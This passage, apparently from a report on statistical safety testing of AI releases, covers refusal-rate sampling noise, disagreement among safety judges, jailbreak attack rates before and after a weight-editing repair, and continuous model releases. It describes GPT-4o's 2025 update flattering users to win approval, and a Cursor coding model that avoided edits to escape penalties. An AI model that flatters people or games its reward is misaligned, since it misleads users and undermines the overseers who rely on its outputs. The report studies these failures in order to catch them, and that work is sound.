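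*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) kept the models fixed and varied how they generated text. Larsen sampled 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from each of four open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across the 20 responses. Even at temperature zero, verdicts differed for 5% to 12% of prompts, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge that classified the responses.

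For Llama-3.1-8B, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. Larsen therefore recommends sampling several responses per prompt, which helps identify the prompts on which a model is unreliable. But one response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate, and a company that wants only that average learns more by adding new prompts than by repeating old ones.

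The choice of judge can decide whether a model passes. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judged the same 190 responses. GPT-4o counted 12.1% as compliance and GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%, so a 5% cap on the measured rate would have passed with one judge and failed with the other. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares judges on responses from two Llama models under an automated jailbreak attack:

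| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful Llama-3 responses, mostly answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of the harmless responses, or about 7%, and nearly all of these were refusals. At that rate, a perfectly safe model would get about 21 false alarms in 300 samples and would almost never pass a test that allows no flagged responses.

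*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited model judges against 6,442 human-checked labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance under adversarial attack. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are better at spotting explicit harms, such as violence, than bad advice in regulated fields, such as finance. A company can correct a measured rate for a judge's errors, but only if people have labelled enough responses of the same kind.

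### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A precise test can still miss a change that it doesn't measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

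More samples wouldn't have helped, because none of the tests measured sycophancy. The user trial was also a weak check on this change, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had added the same kind of rating to the training reward. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well on both. Separate test data can't fix a measure that rewards the wrong behaviour, because it corrects for random error.

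The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to test some models with volunteers first.

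### Rollback and repair without retraining

Rollback works only if the company has kept an earlier version that is still safe for its current users. Frequent updates increase the number of models that a rollback may discard. If a company produced a checkpoint every five hours and took three days to notice a fault, it would have trained about 14 more models on top of the faulty one and might have to discard them all.

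SPECTRA, the method that Chhabra and colleagues propose, instead repairs a fine-tuned model by editing its weights, without further training. They first find a refusal direction $r$ in the original aligned model, from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then change selected weight matrices $W$ in the fine-tuned model to

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W,$$

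where $\Pi$ projects onto the directions in which the matrix's output is strongest on harmful prompts. An output $h$ becomes $h + \alpha\,(r^\top\Pi h)\,r$. The edit should therefore push harmful prompts strongly towards refusal and leave most harmless ones almost unchanged.

The edit was tested on five public models that other developers had fine-tuned for specialist fields. The table shows attack success rates before and after the edit. GCG is an automated attack that adds a misleading string to the prompt.

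| Model | GCG attack | Harmful requests in the model's field | Change in false refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 |
| Llama-2, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

The repair worked much better on Gemma than on two of the three Llama models. The largest repair also lowered the Gemma finance model's score on a reading test from 91% to 86%. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit separately for each model. A developer who tries several strengths and keeps the one that looks best is again choosing a model because its estimate is low, so the repaired model needs to be tested on prompts that weren't used for tuning.

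The company could also leave the weights alone and change how it picks responses. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* samples several responses to each prompt and shows the user the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. A higher $\lambda$ lowers the expected cost of the ideal policy, so the company can find a suitable value with a simple search on a small set of prompts. The company could tighten a limit this way without retraining, but the method can't help with a prompt if every sampled response is harmful.

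### Users who supply the training data

A release test protects users only from models that fail it before they are deployed. The Seldonian algorithm for insulin learns from data produced by an existing treatment policy, and it doesn't make that policy safe. A company can train in the same way on conversations with its released assistant, so that users meet only tested models. But those conversations become less useful as the candidate becomes less like the released model, which limits how much the candidate can learn between releases.

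Jackson and colleagues avoid stale data by releasing new checkpoints of Cursor's coding model often, and they test each one before release. At one release every five hours, a company would run about 1,750 tests a year. To support a 1% ceiling on the violation rate in all of them with 95% confidence, it would need about 1,040 violation-free samples per test, or 1.8 million new prompts a year. If it tested less often than it released, its users would be generating training data with untested models.

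Cursor's tests check for significant regressions, and a slow change could pass many tests in a row. At one point, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

Some harms also depend on how real people react over a long conversation, so testing on recorded prompts can't reveal them. To show that fewer than 0.1% of conversations cause such a harm, a company would need about 3,000 conversations with users in which it never occurs. If the true rate were 3%, a trial of that size would harm about 90 users. The company could stop at the first case, after about 33 conversations on average, but only if it recognised the harm immediately. With GPT-4o, OpenAI took about two days after the full rollout to recognise the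 harm.
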